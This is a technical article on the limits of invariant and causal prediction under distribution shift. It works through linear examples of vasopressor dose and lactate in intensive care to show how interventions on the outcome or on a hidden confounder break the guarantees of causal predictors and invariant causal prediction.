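# Limits of invariant prediction when the outcome or a hidden confounder is intervened on

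## Invariant predictors and the shifts they are built for

Invariant prediction is an approach in statistics and machine learning to making predictions that hold up on data unlike a model's training data. The usual method, pooled training (also known as empirical risk minimisation), combines all the available data and minimises the average error. It works well as long as new cases come from the same mixture of sources. An invariant predictor uses only those relationships with the outcome that are the same in every source, on the reasoning that a relationship that held across known differences is more likely to hold across new ones. Under some assumptions, a mathematical guarantee covers changes of any size to the predictor variables, but not changes to how the outcome comes about or to unmeasured causes it shares with those variables.

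*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger et al., 2025) uses the records of 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China to predict circulatory failure up to eight hours ahead and acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Such a risk score is most valuable in a hospital that has little data of its own, and that hospital will differ from the ones in the training data. Hospitals differ in the hardware and software they use to record vital signs, how readily they prescribe some drugs, and how often they order laboratory tests. Their patients differ too. One of the Chinese databases comes from a children's hospital, and another includes only patients with a suspected infection.

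Only some of the relationships a model learns in one hospital should hold in another. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. This effect should hold in any hospital. Vasopressor use is also associated with higher mortality, because doctors give the drugs to severely ill patients, but the strength of that association depends on each hospital's treatment policy.

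To pin down which relationships carry over, researchers write the situation as a structural causal model: a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Suppose the task is to predict the level of lactate in a patient's blood a few hours ahead (lactate builds up when tissues run short of oxygen). Call this outcome $Y$. Let $X$ be the current vasopressor dose and let $H$ be the severity of the illness, which nobody measures directly. A toy linear model is

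$$X = cH + \varepsilon_X + \delta, \qquad Y = b^*X + dH + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The dose is a direct cause of lactate, and its causal effect $b^*$ is the change in $Y$ if someone raised the dose by one unit and changed nothing else. Severity is a hidden confounder, an unmeasured variable that influences both the predictor and the outcome. The term $\delta$ represents how a particular hospital prescribes. Each hospital is an environment, a setting with its own data distribution. A year or an experimental condition can also be an environment.

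A change in $\delta$ is an intervention on $X$. An intervention is any change to a variable's equation or noise distribution, deliberate or not. A protocol that fixes one dose for everybody is an intervention on $X$, and so is a habit of prescribing a little more. A new treatment that clears lactate faster is an intervention on $Y$. A referral centre that takes in the worst cases from the whole region has, in effect, intervened on $H$.

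### The invariance assumption

Without $H$, the invariance assumption states that the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes is the same in every environment. This follows if $Y = f(X_{\text{causes}}, \varepsilon)$ in every environment, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the causes and has the same distribution everywhere. Among patients whose causes take the value $x$, the outcome then has the distribution of $f(x, \varepsilon)$, which does not depend on the hospital. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, rightly calls the proof trivial. The substantive part is the premise that neither the equation for $Y$ nor the distribution of its noise changes.

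Economists had the idea of invariance first. Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) used a property called autonomy. An equation in a system is autonomous if it stays the same when someone replaces one of the others. Forecasting the effect of a new policy requires autonomy, because the policy replaces some equations and the forecast relies on the rest. The computer scientist Judea Pearl credits Haavelmo with the view that an economic model describes a series of hypothetical experiments.

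Haavelmo reasoned from causes to invariance. Seventy years later, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reversed this in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, where they test which sets of predictors have a stable relation to $Y$ across environments and infer causes from the predictors common to those sets. Their examples also show why the assumption is about direct causes. If a predictor acts on $Y$ only through an intermediate variable, an environment that alters the intermediate step also alters the predictor's relation to $Y$. Leaving out one of several direct causes can also make the relation between the remaining predictors and $Y$ change across environments.

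Peters and colleagues say early on that the method is limited to settings with "no intervention on the target or a hidden confounder". They add that an analyst can often verify the part about the target. This is plausible in a genetics laboratory, where the staff know which gene they deleted. It is much less plausible for hospitals, where an environment is little more than a name on a database and nobody has a full list of how the hospitals differ.

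A causal predictor, which uses the direct causes of $Y$ with their true causal effects, is one of several invariant predictors. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, call a set of predictors invariant if $Y$ is independent of the environment given their values. Such a set can include effects of $Y$ if the environments do not change how $Y$ produces them. For example, a symptom that follows from organ failure in the same way in every hospital is a good predictor of organ failure. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for any fixed intervention of the kind they allow, the best rule that also uses stable effects is at least as accurate as one restricted to direct causes. They too assume that nothing intervenes on $Y$.

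Now bring $H$ back. The assumption fails as stated, even if the hospitals differ only in how they prescribe. Where doctors reserve vasopressors for the sickest patients, a high dose is strong evidence of severe illness. Where they prescribe on looser grounds, the same dose is weaker evidence. If $H$ and the noise terms have mean zero, and $\delta$ varies from patient to patient around zero independently of them, the least-squares slope of $Y$ on $X$ in a given hospital is

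$$b^* + \frac{cd\,E[H^2]}{c^2E[H^2] + E[\varepsilon_X^2] + E[\delta^2]},$$

which changes with $\delta$ and approaches $b^*$ only as prescribing becomes very erratic. Pooled training returns some blend of these slopes that depends on which hospitals happened to contribute.

The remainder $Y - b^*X = dH + \varepsilon_Y$ still has the same distribution in every hospital, although it is no longer independent of $X$. Peters and colleagues propose testing this weaker invariance when hidden variables are present. In *Causality-oriented robustness*, Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) prove that in linear models with a hidden confounder, the distribution of $Y$ given its observed direct causes generally varies between environments, but the mean squared error of the causal predictor stays constant as long as only $X$ shifts.

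### Why the causal predictor is worst-case optimal

Take a rule that predicts $Y$ by $bX$, for any number $b$. As before, $H$ and the noise terms have mean zero and $\delta$ is independent of them. Substituting the two equations gives

$$Y - bX = \big[\,dH + \varepsilon_Y + (b^*-b)(cH + \varepsilon_X)\,\big] + (b^*-b)\,\delta.$$

The bracket does not contain $\delta$, so squaring and averaging leaves no cross term:

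$$E[(Y-bX)^2] = K(b) + (b^*-b)^2\,E[\delta^2].$$

$K(b)$ is the rule's error in a hospital with no shift. For every $b$ other than $b^*$, the second term grows without limit as the shift grows. At $b = b^*$ that term is zero, and the error stays at $K(b^*) = d^2E[H^2] + E[\varepsilon_Y^2]$ whatever the hospital's prescribing habits. So if the shift can be arbitrarily large, $b^*$ is the only coefficient whose worst-case error is finite. Shen and colleagues prove the same result for many predictors at once, some of which may be effects of $Y$.

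A method's robustness set is the set of test distributions over which it minimizes its worst-case error. For the causal predictor, this set includes every distribution that independent shifts in $X$ can produce, at any strength and along any shift direction (the combination of variables along which an intervention moves the data).

*Anchor regression* (2018) points out that causal coefficients usually predict worse than ordinary least squares on data like the training data, while least squares can have arbitrarily high error after an intervention. In the toy model, let $s$ be the variance of $X$ in an unshifted hospital and $k$ the covariance there between $X$ and the remainder $dH + \varepsilon_Y$. Least squares fitted in that hospital uses the dose as a clue to severity, and its error there is lower than the causal predictor's by $k^2/s$. Under a shift, its error rises by $(k^2/s^2)\,E[\delta^2]$,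 so the two rules have equal error when $E[\delta^2] = s$. The causal coefficient therefore predicts better only if the new hospital's shift is larger, in mean square, than the entire variance the dose had in training. That is a big shift, so there is good reason to use a compromise between the two rules when smaller shifts are expected.

The proof also assumes that $b^*$ is known. It is identifiable if the training distributions, given unlimited data, determine it uniquely. When there is a hidden confounder, the classical method is instrumental-variables regression, which can use the environment as a source of variation in $X$ unrelated to $H$. According to Shen and colleagues, this method requires that interventions act only on the predictors and that there be more environments than predictors. The intensive-care study has only nine databases, but between 100 and 200 predictors per task.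 Shifts in variance carry more information than shifts in mean, so two environments can be enough with them, but only if the shifts affect every predictor and do not affect $Y$ or $H$.

The argument depends on that last condition, that no intervention acts on $Y$ or $H$. The causal predictor's error includes both $d^2E[H^2]$ and $E[\varepsilon_Y^2]$, which the proof treats as fixed. If a referral centre doubles the variance of severity, the first term doubles. If lactate becomes noisier, the second term grows. The worst case is a change in the coefficient. If the drug's effect in the new hospital is $b'$ instead of $b^*$, the causal predictor's error gains a term $(b'-b^*)^2E[X^2]$. This term grows with the size of $X$, which is the problem that using $b^*$ was supposed to remove.

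Shen and colleagues show that if the mean square of the noise in $Y$'s equation is bounded, while shifts in $X$ remain unlimited, $b^*$ still has the lowest worst-case error. However, its error is no longer constant and can rise as high as the bound. Without a bound, every linear rule has infinite worst-case error, so none can meaningfully be called optimal.

### Interventions in the training data and interventions at deployment

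Bühlmann distinguishes the environments an analyst has observed from the much larger collection in which the predictor may have to work, and he states the invariance assumption separately for each. The analyst can test the assumption only in the observed environments, so testing cannot detect a violation caused by an intervention on $Y$ or $H$ that first occurs outside them.

The intensive-care labels show how easily a shift can include an intervention on the outcome. Londschien and colleagues count a patient as being in circulatory failure if lactate is above 2 mmol/l and mean arterial pressure is either below 65 mmHg or under treatment to raise it. A hospital that is quick to treat falling pressure will therefore record more failures among patients in the same physical condition. Its prescribing policy affects both a predictor and, through the definition of failure, the outcome.

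If the training hospitals already differ in this respect, the relation between $Y$ and its direct causes differs among them, and enough data will reveal the difference. Barring exact cancellations, no set of predictors then passes the invariance test, and the search procedure of Peters and colleagues returns no causes, which leaves the analyst without a causal predictor but with a warning that something is wrong.

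Suppose instead that all the training hospitals follow one policy and the new hospital follows another. Every test on the training data passes because the assumption is true of those hospitals, but the predictor still fails at the new one. Patient records from the new hospital may not reveal the problem. If all the predictors are causes of $Y$, a change to $Y$'s equation leaves their distribution unchanged, so the change is visible only in the outcomes, which arrive late. Shen and colleagues describe a task of this sort, predicting patients' heart rates 48 hours after admission to intensive care, in which a new hospital has plenty of predictor data but few measured outcomes.

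Deploying a predictor can cause the shift. Kühne and colleagues imagine an insurer whose pricing formula uses a car's safety features and its colour. Customers who work out the formula can choose another colour and pay less without becoming less likely to claim. If they install safety features, both the premium and the true risk fall. A formula that uses only direct causes is unaffected by the choice of colour, but it doesn't protect the insurer against customers who drive less carefully once insured, because that changes the chance of a claim without changing either predictor.

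### Covariate, label and concept shift

Much of the machine-learning literature classifies shifts by what changes in the data, without specifying the cause. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the predictors changes but the distribution of $Y$ given the predictors stays the same. In a label shift, the distribution of $Y$ changes but the distribution of the predictors given $Y$ stays the same. For example, an infection may become twice as common while infected patients have the same symptoms as before. In a concept shift, the distribution of $Y$ given the measured predictors changes. These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, the probability of infection given a fever depends on how common infection is, so a label shift is normally also a concept shift.

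For a linear model with additive noise, interventions map onto these types as follows.

| Intervention on | Type of shift | Causal predictor's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A direct cause of $Y$, no hidden confounder | Covariate | Constant |
| A direct cause of $Y$, with a hidden confounder | Covariate and, in general, concept | Constant |
| An effect of $Y$ that is among the predictors | Concept, usually with a change in the predictors too | Constant |
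| $Y$, when all predictors are its causes | Concept | Changes |
| $Y$, when all predictors are its effects and there is no hidden confounder | Label, normally with concept | Changes |
| $H$ | In general covariate and concept together | Changes |

The constant error in the first row depends on the noise being additive. Kühne and colleagues note that without additive noise, the error of a rule based on direct causes can vary under pure covariate shift, for instance because the new hospital has more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. Even then, the rule is still the best available from those predictors.

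Concept shift does not reliably indicate that the causal predictor will fail. If the relation between dose and lactate differs between two hospitals, the reason may be a harmless difference in prescribing when severity confounds the relation, or it may be a change in how lactate responds to the drug, which would ruin the prediction. To tell these apart, an analyst needs the remainder $Y - b^*X$, which has the same distribution in both hospitals in the harmless case. Computing it requires both the true coefficient $b^*$ and measured outcomes from the new hospital.

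## One linear model under shifts in the predictor, the outcome and a hidden confounder

A model small enough to solve by hand gives the size of the damage when something other than $X$ shifts. Shen and colleagues use one with a single predictor,

$$X = \varepsilon_x, \qquad Y = 2X + \varepsilon_y,$$

where both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. To keep the hospital example, let $X$ be the vasopressor dose and $Y$ the later lactate level, both in arbitrary units and relative to their averages. Severity, the hidden confounder $H$, no longer has a symbol of its own, but it contributes to both noise terms and is the reason for their covariance.

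The causal slope is 2. Predicting $2X$ leaves an error of $\varepsilon_y$, so the mean squared error is 1. Least squares gives the slope $E[XY]/E[X^2] = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5$. Its error is $\varepsilon_y - 0.5\varepsilon_x$, so its mean squared error is $1 - 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. On patients like those in the training data, the causal slope's mean squared error is a third higher than that of least squares.

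### The error under any shift

Suppose a new hospital adds a shift $v_x$ to the equation for $X$ and a shift $v_y$ to the equation for $Y$:

$$X = \varepsilon_x + v_x, \qquad Y = 2X + \varepsilon_y + v_y.$$

The shifts are independent of the noise terms, though not necessarily of each other. Three numbers describe them: $m_x = E[v_x^2]$, $m_y = E[v_y^2]$ and $c = E[v_xv_y]$. (In the previous section $c$ was the effect of $H$ on $X$; from here on it is this cross moment.) The rule $bX$ is wrong by $(2-b)(\varepsilon_x + v_x) + \varepsilon_y + v_y$, so its mean squared error is

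$$(2-b)^2(1+m_x) + 2(2-b)(0.5+c) + 1 + m_y.$$

The first term is the price of departing from the causal slope, and it grows with the spread of the doses. The last two, $1 + m_y$, are the noise in the outcome's own equation, and the choice of $b$ has no effect on them. Only the middle term can be negative. It measures how much the dose reveals about the rest of the lactate equation, and it is the reason a non-causal slope can predict better. The error is lowest at

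$$b = 2 + \frac{0.5+c}{1+m_x}, \qquad \text{where it equals} \qquad 1 + m_y - \frac{(0.5+c)^2}{1+m_x}.$$

This analysis does not depend on the shape of the distributions. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) write the error of any linear rule as a quadratic form in the second moments of $X$ and $Y$. Their formula holds whenever those moments are finite, even if no causal model generated the data.

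Now let each shift have a mean square of 9, which is nine times the variance of the dose in training. A shift in $H$ enters the equations for both the dose and the outcome, so it can move them in the same direction or in opposite directions.

| What shifts | $m_x$ | $m_y$ | $c$ | Error of causal slope (2) | Error of least squares (2.5) | Best slope | Error of best slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
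| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| $X$ alone | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.05 | 0.975 |
| $Y$ alone | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 9.75 | 2.5 | 9.75 |
| $H$, pushing both equations the same way | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 2.95 | 0.975 |
| $H$, pushing them in opposite ways | 9 | 9 | −9 | 10 | 21 | 1.15 | 2.775 |

### Shifts in the predictor and in the outcome

When only prescribing changes, the causal slope's error stays at 1, as expected from the theory, while the error of least squares rises from 0.75 to 3. The best slope is still 2.05 rather than 2, because an independent addition to the dose weakens but does not remove its link with severity. If the hospital assigned doses at random, $X$ would be independent of $H$, the 0.5 in the formula would disappear and the best slope would be exactly 2. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) calls such interventions confounding-removing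 and proves that the causal function minimises the worst-case error over them.

When only $Y$ shifts, the formula gives every slope the same penalty of 9, so no choice of slope avoids it. Suppose the new hospital has its own treatment that raises lactate in some patients and lowers it in others, regardless of the vasopressor dose. The dose then contains no information about the added variation. The causal predictor's error is no longer constant, but neither is any other linear rule's, and least squares keeps its small lead of 0.25.

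More labelled patients would not help either, since the best slope is the same as in training. A measurement that responds to lactate would help. Suppose the records include a second blood marker equal to $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Predicting $Y$ by that marker gives an error of 1 under every shift in the table, as long as nothing alters the marker's relation to $Y$. A rule restricted to the causes of $Y$ cannot use this marker.

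Berarducci and colleagues simulate such a case, in which a hidden variable confounds $X_1$ and $Y$, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. In one of the two training environments, shifts act on $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$. The causal coefficients are 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, but as their method puts more weight on robustness, its coefficients approach about 0.44 and −0.92. The method uses $X_2$ because the shift in $Y$ also changes $X_2$. The coefficient of −0.92 is badly wrong as an estimate of the effect of $X_2$ on $Y$, but it makes sense for predicting $Y$ under more shifts of the same kind.

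### Shifts in the confounder

The direction in which the shift moves the data explains the two rows for $H$. If $H$ adds the same amount $v$ to both equations, the dose rises by $v$ and lactate rises by $3v$, of which $2v$ comes through the drug and $v$ directly from $H$, so patients move along a line of slope 3. If $H$ adds $v$ to the dose equation and subtracts $v$ from the lactate equation, lactate rises by only $2v - v = v$, and the line has slope 1. A shift in $X$ alone moves patients along a line of slope 2, which is the causal slope, so the causal model's prediction errors don't change.

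Under a shift along a line of slope $s$, the error of a rule with slope $b$ is its training error plus $(s-b)^2m_x$. When the line has slope 3, the least-squares slope differs from it by 0.5, so the least-squares error rises by $0.25 \times 9 = 2.25$, from 0.75 to 3. The causal slope differs by 1, so its error rises by 9. When the line has slope 1, the least-squares slope differs by 1.5 and its error rises by 20.25, while the causal slope differs by 1 and its error again rises by 9.

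Each of these shifts has an invariant predictor, but neither predictor is causal. A rule with slope 3 has an error of 1 however strongly $H$ shifts both equations in the same direction, and a rule with slope 1 has an error of 3 however strongly $H$ shifts them in opposite directions.

The formula also gives the confounder shift needed to reverse the usual ranking. Least squares beats the causal slope whenever $c > (m_x - 1)/4$, regardless of $m_y$. With $m_x = 9$, the condition is $c > 2$, which is met if the shift moves the lactate equation a little over two ninths as much as the dose equation, in the same direction. A hospital whose patients vary more in severity could easily meet that condition, because severity is what made least squares attractive.

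Real shifts will usually mix these cases. In a second example from Shen and colleagues, the intervention acts on both equations, but mostly on $X$. The second moments $m_x$, $m_y$ and $c$ are in the proportions 1.25, 0.06 and 0.15. The causal slope's error then rises slowly as the intervention gets stronger, and their method, DRIG, gives a slope of 2.12 at its strongest setting.

The best argument for using the causal slope when a confounder may shift is that the direction of the shift may be unknown. Suppose an analyst expects a shift of mean square 9 in some confounder but cannot tell whether it will push the two equations in the same direction or in opposite directions. The causal slope, $b = 2$, has an error of 10 in both cases. Moving $b$ away from 2 in either direction lowers one of the two errors and raises the other above 10, so the causal slope has the lowest worst-case error.

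A slope chosen for one direction of shift can have a large error under another. The slope 2.95 has an error of 0.975 if $H$ shifts both equations in the same direction, 35.2 if it shifts them in opposite directions, and about 9.1 if the shift acts on $X$ alone. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* shows the same trade-off more generally. A non-causal function can have a lower worst-case error when the interventions do not remove confounding, but this advantage is not robust to a mistake about which interventions will occur. The causal slope is a sound hedge against an unknown direction, but it does not protect against a large shift, and its error of 10 is still ten times its error in training.

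### Why an intervention on $H$ can be an intervention on $Y$

The examples distinguish shifts that act on $H$ from shifts that act on $Y$, but an analyst who has not measured $H$ cannot always tell them apart. The noise in the lactate equation is $\varepsilon_y = dH + u$, where $u$ is whatever else affects lactate, and the data contain only this sum. If its variance goes up by 9, patients may have become more varied in severity, or $u$ may have become noisier. When $H$ has no effect on $X$, the two explanations give the same distribution of $X$ and $Y$.

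Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, state that intervening on a hidden cause of $Y$ amounts to intervening directly on $Y$. They therefore allow for a hidden cause only if its own equation is the same in every environment. They also assume that it does not affect the other direct causes of $Y$. This rules out the hospital example, where severity influences the dose. In that example, an intervention on $H$ amounts to simultaneous interventions on $X$ and $Y$ with correlated shifts (a nonzero $c$).

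Assuming "no intervention on $Y$" therefore also means assuming that none of the outcome's unmeasured causes changed. In a hospital, these causes include severity, earlier treatment, diet and many others.

Gu and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They show that with enough variety in the interventions on the measured variables, their method finds the observed direct causes of $Y$ and the direct causes of the hidden variable, and the latter substitute for the hidden variable. If severity depended on age, for example, a rule that included age could remain valid in a hospital with older patients. It would still fail in a hospital where patients of the same age were sicker, because the equation for severity would have changed.

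### Two models with the same training data

Even with better training data, the analyst may not be able to tell which row of the table to prepare for. Suppose the training hospitals differ only in how they prescribe. With enough data, the analyst can learn from these differences that the causal slope is 2 and that the noise terms have variance 1 and covariance 0.5, but at least two models fit these values equally well.

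In the one-confounder model, severity $H$ has variance 1 and enters both equations with the coefficient, or loading, $\sqrt{0.5}$. Each equation also has independent noise of variance 0.5. The combined confounder and noise terms therefore each have variance $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, and their covariance across the two equations is $\sqrt{0.5} \times \sqrt{0.5} = 0.5$.

In the two-confounder model, severity has a loading of 0.8 on both the dose and lactate. The second confounder, staffing, has loadings of $\sqrt{0.14}$ on the dose and $-\sqrt{0.14}$ on lactate. Well-staffed units give slightly more of the drug, and their patients clear lactate slightly faster for reasons other than the drug. The two confounders are independent, each with variance 1. With independent noise of variance 0.22 in each equation, the dose and lactate each have variance $0.64 + 0.14 + 0.22 = 1$, and their covariance is $0.64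 - 0.14 = 0.5$.

If all the variables are normally distributed, the two models give the same joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$. They also agree in every hospital that adds its own independent variation to the dose, and in a trial that fixes the dose at any level, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

An independent shift of mean square 18 in a confounder affects the two models differently. In the one-confounder model, both equations receive a shift of mean square 9 in the same direction. The errors are the same as in the table, 10 for the causal slope and 3 for least squares, and the best slope is 2.95. In the two-confounder model, if the shift acts on staffing, both equations receive a shift of mean square $0.14 \times 18 = 2.52$, but in opposite directions. The causal slope then has an error of 3.52 and least squares 6.42, and the best slope is about 1.43. This reverses the ranking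 of the causal slope and least squares, which could not have been predicted from the training data.

The models also give different best slopes when $H$ is constant, as in a unit that admits patients of only one severity grade. In the one-confounder model this removes all the confounding, so the best slope in that unit, with a suitable intercept, is the causal one. In the two-confounder model staffing still varies and leaves a covariance of −0.14, so the best slope is about 1.61.

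Training data in which the confounder does shift would show which slope to use, as long as later shifts resemble it. Suppose two hospitals differ only by a shift in $H$ that pushes both equations the same way. $E[X^2]$ then differs by 9 between them and $E[XY]$ by 27. The ratio of the second difference to the first is 3, which is the slope of the line along which the shift moves patients. Berarducci and colleagues base their estimator on this comparison of second moments, generalised to many predictors. If $H$ pushes the equations in opposite ways, the ratio is 1. If only $Y$ shifts, both differences are zero and the comparison gives no slope.

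Such data would not reveal the causal slope, however. The comparison returns it only if the average product of the predictor and the causal remainder, here $E[X(Y-2X)] = 0.5 + c$, is the same in both hospitals, which requires $c$ to be zero. The analyst cannot check whether $c$ is zero, because a rival model with causal slope 3, noise covariance −0.5 and a shift only in $X$ gives the same distributions in both hospitals as the original model, with causal slope 2 and a shifted $H$. The remainder $Y - 3X$ has the same distribution in both hospitals, so a rule with slope 3 has the same error in each and would pass a test of invariance on those remainders.

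*Anchor regression* states the same limitation for its own method: if environments act directly on $Y$ or on hidden confounders, the causal coefficients are no longer identifiable. This may not matter for prediction. If future hospitals differ in the way the two training hospitals did, slope 3 is a good choice under either model. If a future hospital changes only its prescribing, slope 3 is safe under the rival model, but its error rises by $m_x$ under the original one.

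### Shifts in mean, in variance and in slope

The errors in the table depend on the shift only through its mean square. A rule with a fixed intercept therefore has the same error whether the shift is a constant 3 or random with mean 0 and variance 9. The constant shift is much easier to correct, because changing the intercept is enough.

Suppose the new hospital's analyser reads every lactate value 3 units too high. This shift in $Y$ alone raises the error of least squares from 0.75 to 9.75. Adding 3 to the intercept brings the error back to 0.75. The hospital can estimate that correction from the average prediction error of a few patients. With 20 patients, the expected error is about 0.79 because the correction is uncertain. The same correction works for a constant shift in $X$ or $H$, because subtracting the new averages removes the shift. Least squares then predicts better than the causal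 slope again.

The same kind of shift can cause serious errors if it occurs during training and is ignored. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives a linear example in which the environments differ in the mean of a hidden confounder. $Y$ increases with $X$ within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

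In this model, pooling data from two hospitals can reverse the sign of the least-squares slope. Suppose one hospital has constant shifts of 3 in the dose equation and −9 in the lactate equation, and the other has shifts of −3 and 9. The slope is 2.5 within each hospital but −0.65 on the pooled data. Fitting a separate intercept for each hospital restores the slope of 2.5.

Reddy and colleagues instead give the model summary statistics of $X$ for each environment, such as its mean, and this recovers the right direction in their example. In the two-hospital case, the mean dose is enough to work out the correct intercept. A new hospital could then use the rule without waiting for outcomes, if it differs from the others through the same confounder. They also point out that a shift in a confounder can change both the distribution of $X$ given $Y$ and that of $Y$ given $X$, so methods that assume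 pure label shift do no better than those that assume pure covariate shift.

A random shift with mean zero does not change the averages, so a new intercept does not reduce the error. If the shift comes from $H$, a new slope can help. Refitting on patients from the new hospital would move the slope to 2.95 or 1.15, depending on the direction, and reduce the error to 0.975 or 2.775. This requires doses and outcomes for the same patients, but not many patients are needed when there is only one predictor. With 20 patients and normally distributed data, estimating the slope adds about 6 per cent to the error. If the random shift is in $Y$ alone, refitting gives the same slope of 2.5 and does not reduce the error.

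If the drug's effect changes so that the causal slope in the new hospital is 3 instead of 2, and nothing else changes, the error of the old causal rule rises from 1 to 3 and that of least squares from 0.75 to 1.75. If the hospital also varies its doses more, with $m_x = 9$, the errors become 12 and 4. Refitting the slope gives an error of 0.75 in the first case and 0.975 in the second. Changing only the intercept does not help here, because the mistake is proportional to each patient's dose.

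## Invariant causal prediction when an environment acts on the outcome

The linear example took its causal slope from known equations. With only data, an analyst first has to find out which predictors are causes of $Y$. Invariant causal prediction, the search procedure of Peters and colleagues, does this by elimination:

1. Take every subset of the predictors, including the empty one, and test whether $Y$ has the same relation to that subset in every environment.
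2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5 per cent.
3. Return the predictors that belong to every subset kept. If the test rejects all subsets, return the empty set.

In the faster of the two linear versions of invariant causal prediction, step 1 fits one regression to the pooled data for each subset of predictors and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment. Each extra predictor doubles the number of subsets, so an analyst with many predictors has to shortlist them first.

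Let $S^*$ be the set of direct causes and $\hat S$ the set returned. If $S^*$ is invariant and the test is valid, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof needs only one of the many tests, the test of $S^*$, to give the correct result. If that test is valid, it keeps $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever $S^*$ is kept, the intersection of the kept subsets contains nothing outside $S^*$. The guarantee limits false inclusions but not omissions, so an empty set always satisfies it.

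The method must intersect the invariant subsets because there is usually more than one. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that if the environments leave $Y$'s equation unchanged but disturb $Y$'s causes and effects enough, the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of $Y$ and none of its direct or indirect effects. Their intersection is therefore the set of direct causes.

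Peters and colleagues tested invariant causal prediction on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of unmodified yeast, and the other came from 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. For each target gene, they shortlisted ten possible causes and left out any strain that lacked the target. They also held back the strain that lacked the proposed cause and used it to check the prediction. A proposed cause counted as correct if deleting it pushed the target's activity into the top or bottom 1 per cent of its range in unmodified yeast.

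The method produced eight pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. A random guess is correct 9.2 per cent of the time, and one or two of the top eight pairs from each of four other methods were correct. Eight pairs is a small sample, and the result depended on discarding targets for which no subset fitted well. With a looser cutoff, 9 of 21 pairs were correct.

### A chain in which no subset is invariant

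Let $X_1$ be the vasopressor dose, $Y$ the later lactate level and $X_2$ a blood marker that responds to lactate:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2.$$

There is no hidden confounder, and the noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0. In hospital A they all have variance 1. Hospital B is the same except that $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 4. Regressing $Y$ on each subset gives the following.

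| Predictors | Coefficients in A | Residual variance in A | Coefficients in B | Residual variance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | – | 5 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| $X_2$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/5, 4/5 | 4/5 |

No subset has the same relation to $Y$ in both hospitals. The slope on $X_1$ stays at 1, as expected of a direct cause, but the scatter around the line is four times as large. The regressions that use $X_2$ give the marker more weight because lactate now varies more while the marker's own noise does not. Any increase in the variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ would break invariance for every subset, since every residual variance in the table rises with it.

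The same conclusion follows from the causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. We can add the environment to the graph as a variable $E$, with an arrow to each variable it acts on. Invariance requires $Y$ to be independent of $E$ given the subset, but here an arrow runs directly from $E$ to $Y$, and conditioning on other variables cannot block it.

Concluding that $Y$ depends on $E$ given every subset requires one more assumption, called faithfulness. A distribution is faithful to its graph if every conditional independence in it follows from the graph, so that none arises because numbers happen to cancel. Peters and colleagues show that, under faithfulness, no subset is invariant when an environment acts directly on $Y$. With enough data, the method therefore rejects every subset and returns the empty set. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018), in *Invariant Causal Prediction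 for Sequential Data*, expect this behaviour and call it conservative.

When the test rejects every subset, the empty answer is conservative about causes but provides no invariant predictor. An empty answer is less of a problem when $Y$ has the same distribution in every environment, because the test then keeps the empty subset, and the average of $Y$ is a crude but invariant predictor.

The kept subsets may also have no variable in common. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) found this in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* when they studied countries' fertility rates with continents as environments. Of the three subsets they kept, one contained under-five mortality and the other two contained infant mortality, which is highly correlated with it. The intersection was empty, but they could still conclude that at least one of the two mortality variables was a cause, and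 each subset supplied a usable model. It therefore helps to look at the list of kept subsets as well as their intersection.

### How a wrong subset can pass

When the invariance assumption holds, a weak test does little harm. It accepts too many subsets, but $S^*$ is normally one of them, so the extra subsets can only shrink the estimated set of causes. When an environment acts on $Y$, the test tends to reject $S^*$, and any wrong subset it still accepts can determine the estimate.

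In the chain, the hardest subset to reject contains only $X_2$, the effect of $Y$. With 40 patients per hospital, comparing residual variances almost always rejects $X_1$, because the variances are 1 and 4. For $X_2$, the slopes are 2/3 and 5/6, and a test at the 5 per cent level misses this difference in more than half of samples. Detecting it in 80 per cent of samples takes about 100 patients per hospital. If the test rejects $X_1$ and the empty subset but keeps $X_2$, the method wrongly reports that the marker causes lactate.

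Simulations suggest that such errors are common. Du, Xiang and Soloveychik (2023), in *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable*, generated 200 datasets from random linear models, each with five environments of 300 observations, and changed $Y$'s equation between environments. At a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, invariant causal prediction should return a subset of the true causes at least 95 per cent of the time. It did so in 30.5 per cent of cases, and in 43.5 per cent when the environments also shifted four predictors. This is strong evidence against relying on the empty set as a safeguard.

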